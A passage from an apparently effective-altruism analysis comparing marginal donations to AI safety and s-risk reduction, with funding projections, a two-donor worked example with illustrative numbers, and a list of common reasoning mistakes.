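The donor's estimate of q is even less certain than the curve. When 80,000 Hours revised its framework, it suggested that doubling the resources for a problem might remove 10–100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only about 1% where it is slow. Tractability alone could therefore change q by a factor of 100, and people also disagree about scale.

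### New money for AI safety

AI safety funding could also change a great deal soon. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The projection assumes that the owners of about $370 billion in charitable assets give away 10% a year. It also depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has since done so, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

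If a tenth of the new money went to AI safety, the field would have at least $3.7 billion a year. With the s-risk groups still at $2.1 million, the simple break-even q would drop to 0.06%. That calculation assumes the boom lasts. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter relayed a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher.

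Even a small chance of a crash substantially raises the expected value of extra funding for AI safety research. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the field has $3.7 billion a year and a 10% chance that it has only $500 million. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar is then worth as much on average as in a field certain to have about $2.3 billion, and nearly half of that value comes from the possibility of a crash. However, another of Chen's commenters suggested that money might be worth much less after a crash. A crash could also hurt s-risk groups, since Macroscopic has invested in Anthropic.

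### Two donors

Two donors could agree on every fact and differ only in their values. One gives equal weight to happiness and suffering. The other is suffering-focused and thinks it takes 100 units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering.

Both use invented numbers. They assume that a good future would contain 100 units of happiness and 0.1 units of suffering, that an s-risk would replace it with 100 units of suffering and no happiness, and that extinction would leave neither. They think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 0.1% chance of causing the s-risk. They count only extinction when judging the benefits of AI safety work, and they think s-risk work is a tenth as tractable.

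| | Equal weights | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the good future | 99.9 | 90 |
| Value of the future with the s-risk | −100 | −10,000 |
| Loss from the s-risk ÷ loss from extinction | 2 | 112 |
| After multiplying by relative probability (1%) | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| After multiplying by relative tractability (10%), which gives q | 0.2% | 11% |
| Narrow count, logarithmic returns (0.95% needed) | AI safety wins by about 5 times | S-risk work wins by about 12 times |
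| Narrow count, square-root returns (15% needed) | AI safety wins by about 75 times | AI safety wins narrowly |

If returns are logarithmic, the tractability assumption is more generous than it looks. It means another $2.1 million for the two s-risk groups would reduce s-risks proportionally a tenth as much as another $566 million would reduce extinction risk. If the true figure is a hundredth, the suffering-focused donor's q falls to 1.1%, barely above break-even.

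If the s-risk had a 0.5% chance instead of 0.1%, q would be 1%, and the donor with equal weights would slightly prefer the s-risk gift under logarithmic returns. A large estimated difference in value between the two gifts may therefore depend heavily on a probability that nobody has measured.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has argued in a fundraiser that its work should also appeal to donors who aren't suffering-focused. It cites its research on topics such as AI timelines and malevolent actors, and former fellows who went on to AI safety groups such as Redwood Research. If, as a side benefit, each dollar the s-risk groups use does half as much for AI safety as a dollar spent directly on AI safety, the equal-weights donor's break-even point falls from 0.95% to 0.75%, still well above that donor's q of 0.2%.

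A small change in the good future would affect the suffering-focused donor much more. If that future contained one unit of suffering instead of 0.1, neither it nor preventing extinction would have any value to that donor. AI safety would matter only for its effect on s-risks, and by the broad count each dollar given to it buys at most 5 cents' worth of s-risk work. After the discounts, the s-risk gift would be worth at least eight times as much, whatever the return curve, because both gifts would add to the same pool of work.

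### Common mistakes

1. Using a narrow count for money and a broad one for benefits. A donor might decide that q is 3% for all work that reduces s-risks and compare this with the narrow break-even point of 0.37%. S-risk work seems to win by eight times. On a matching count the break-even point could be as high as 7%, and s-risk work would lose. This mistake can exaggerate the case for s-risks by up to 19 times.

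2. Comparing one corner of a field with the whole of another. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, but only tens of people focus directly on preventing someone from using AI to concentrate power. If that work had $10 million a year, a donor choosing between it and the s-risk groups would need a q of 21%, not 0.37%.

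3. Penalising a small field twice. With square-root returns, a 1% rise achieves less in a small field than in a large one. A donor who judges tractability at each field's present size has already allowed for this, and should use the 0.37% break-even point. Comparing that estimate with the square-root figure of 6.1% makes s-risk work look 16 times worse than it is.

4. Counting improbability twice. The chance that an s-risk happens belongs in scale. A donor who also marks down tractability because "it probably won't happen anyway" makes q 100 times too low if the s-risk is a hundredth as likely as extinction.

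5. Looking only at neglectedness. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that people overweight this factor because it is often the easiest to estimate. Treating the 270-fold gap in funding as a 270-fold advantage assumes that q is 100%. If q is 1%, the advantage is under three times, before any discounts.

6. Discounting only one side. A donor who applies all three discounts to s-risk work and none to AI safety gets a break-even point of 1.9% instead of 0.95%.

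7. Applying the answer for one gift to everyone. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* points out that the framework is for decisions at the margin and is a poor guide for whole research communities or grantmakers. With logarithmic returns and a q of 2%, the first extra dollar does over five times as much good in s-risk work. But if donors kept moving money across, the advantage would be gone once the s-risk groups had about $11 million a year. The other $557 million should stay in AI safety.
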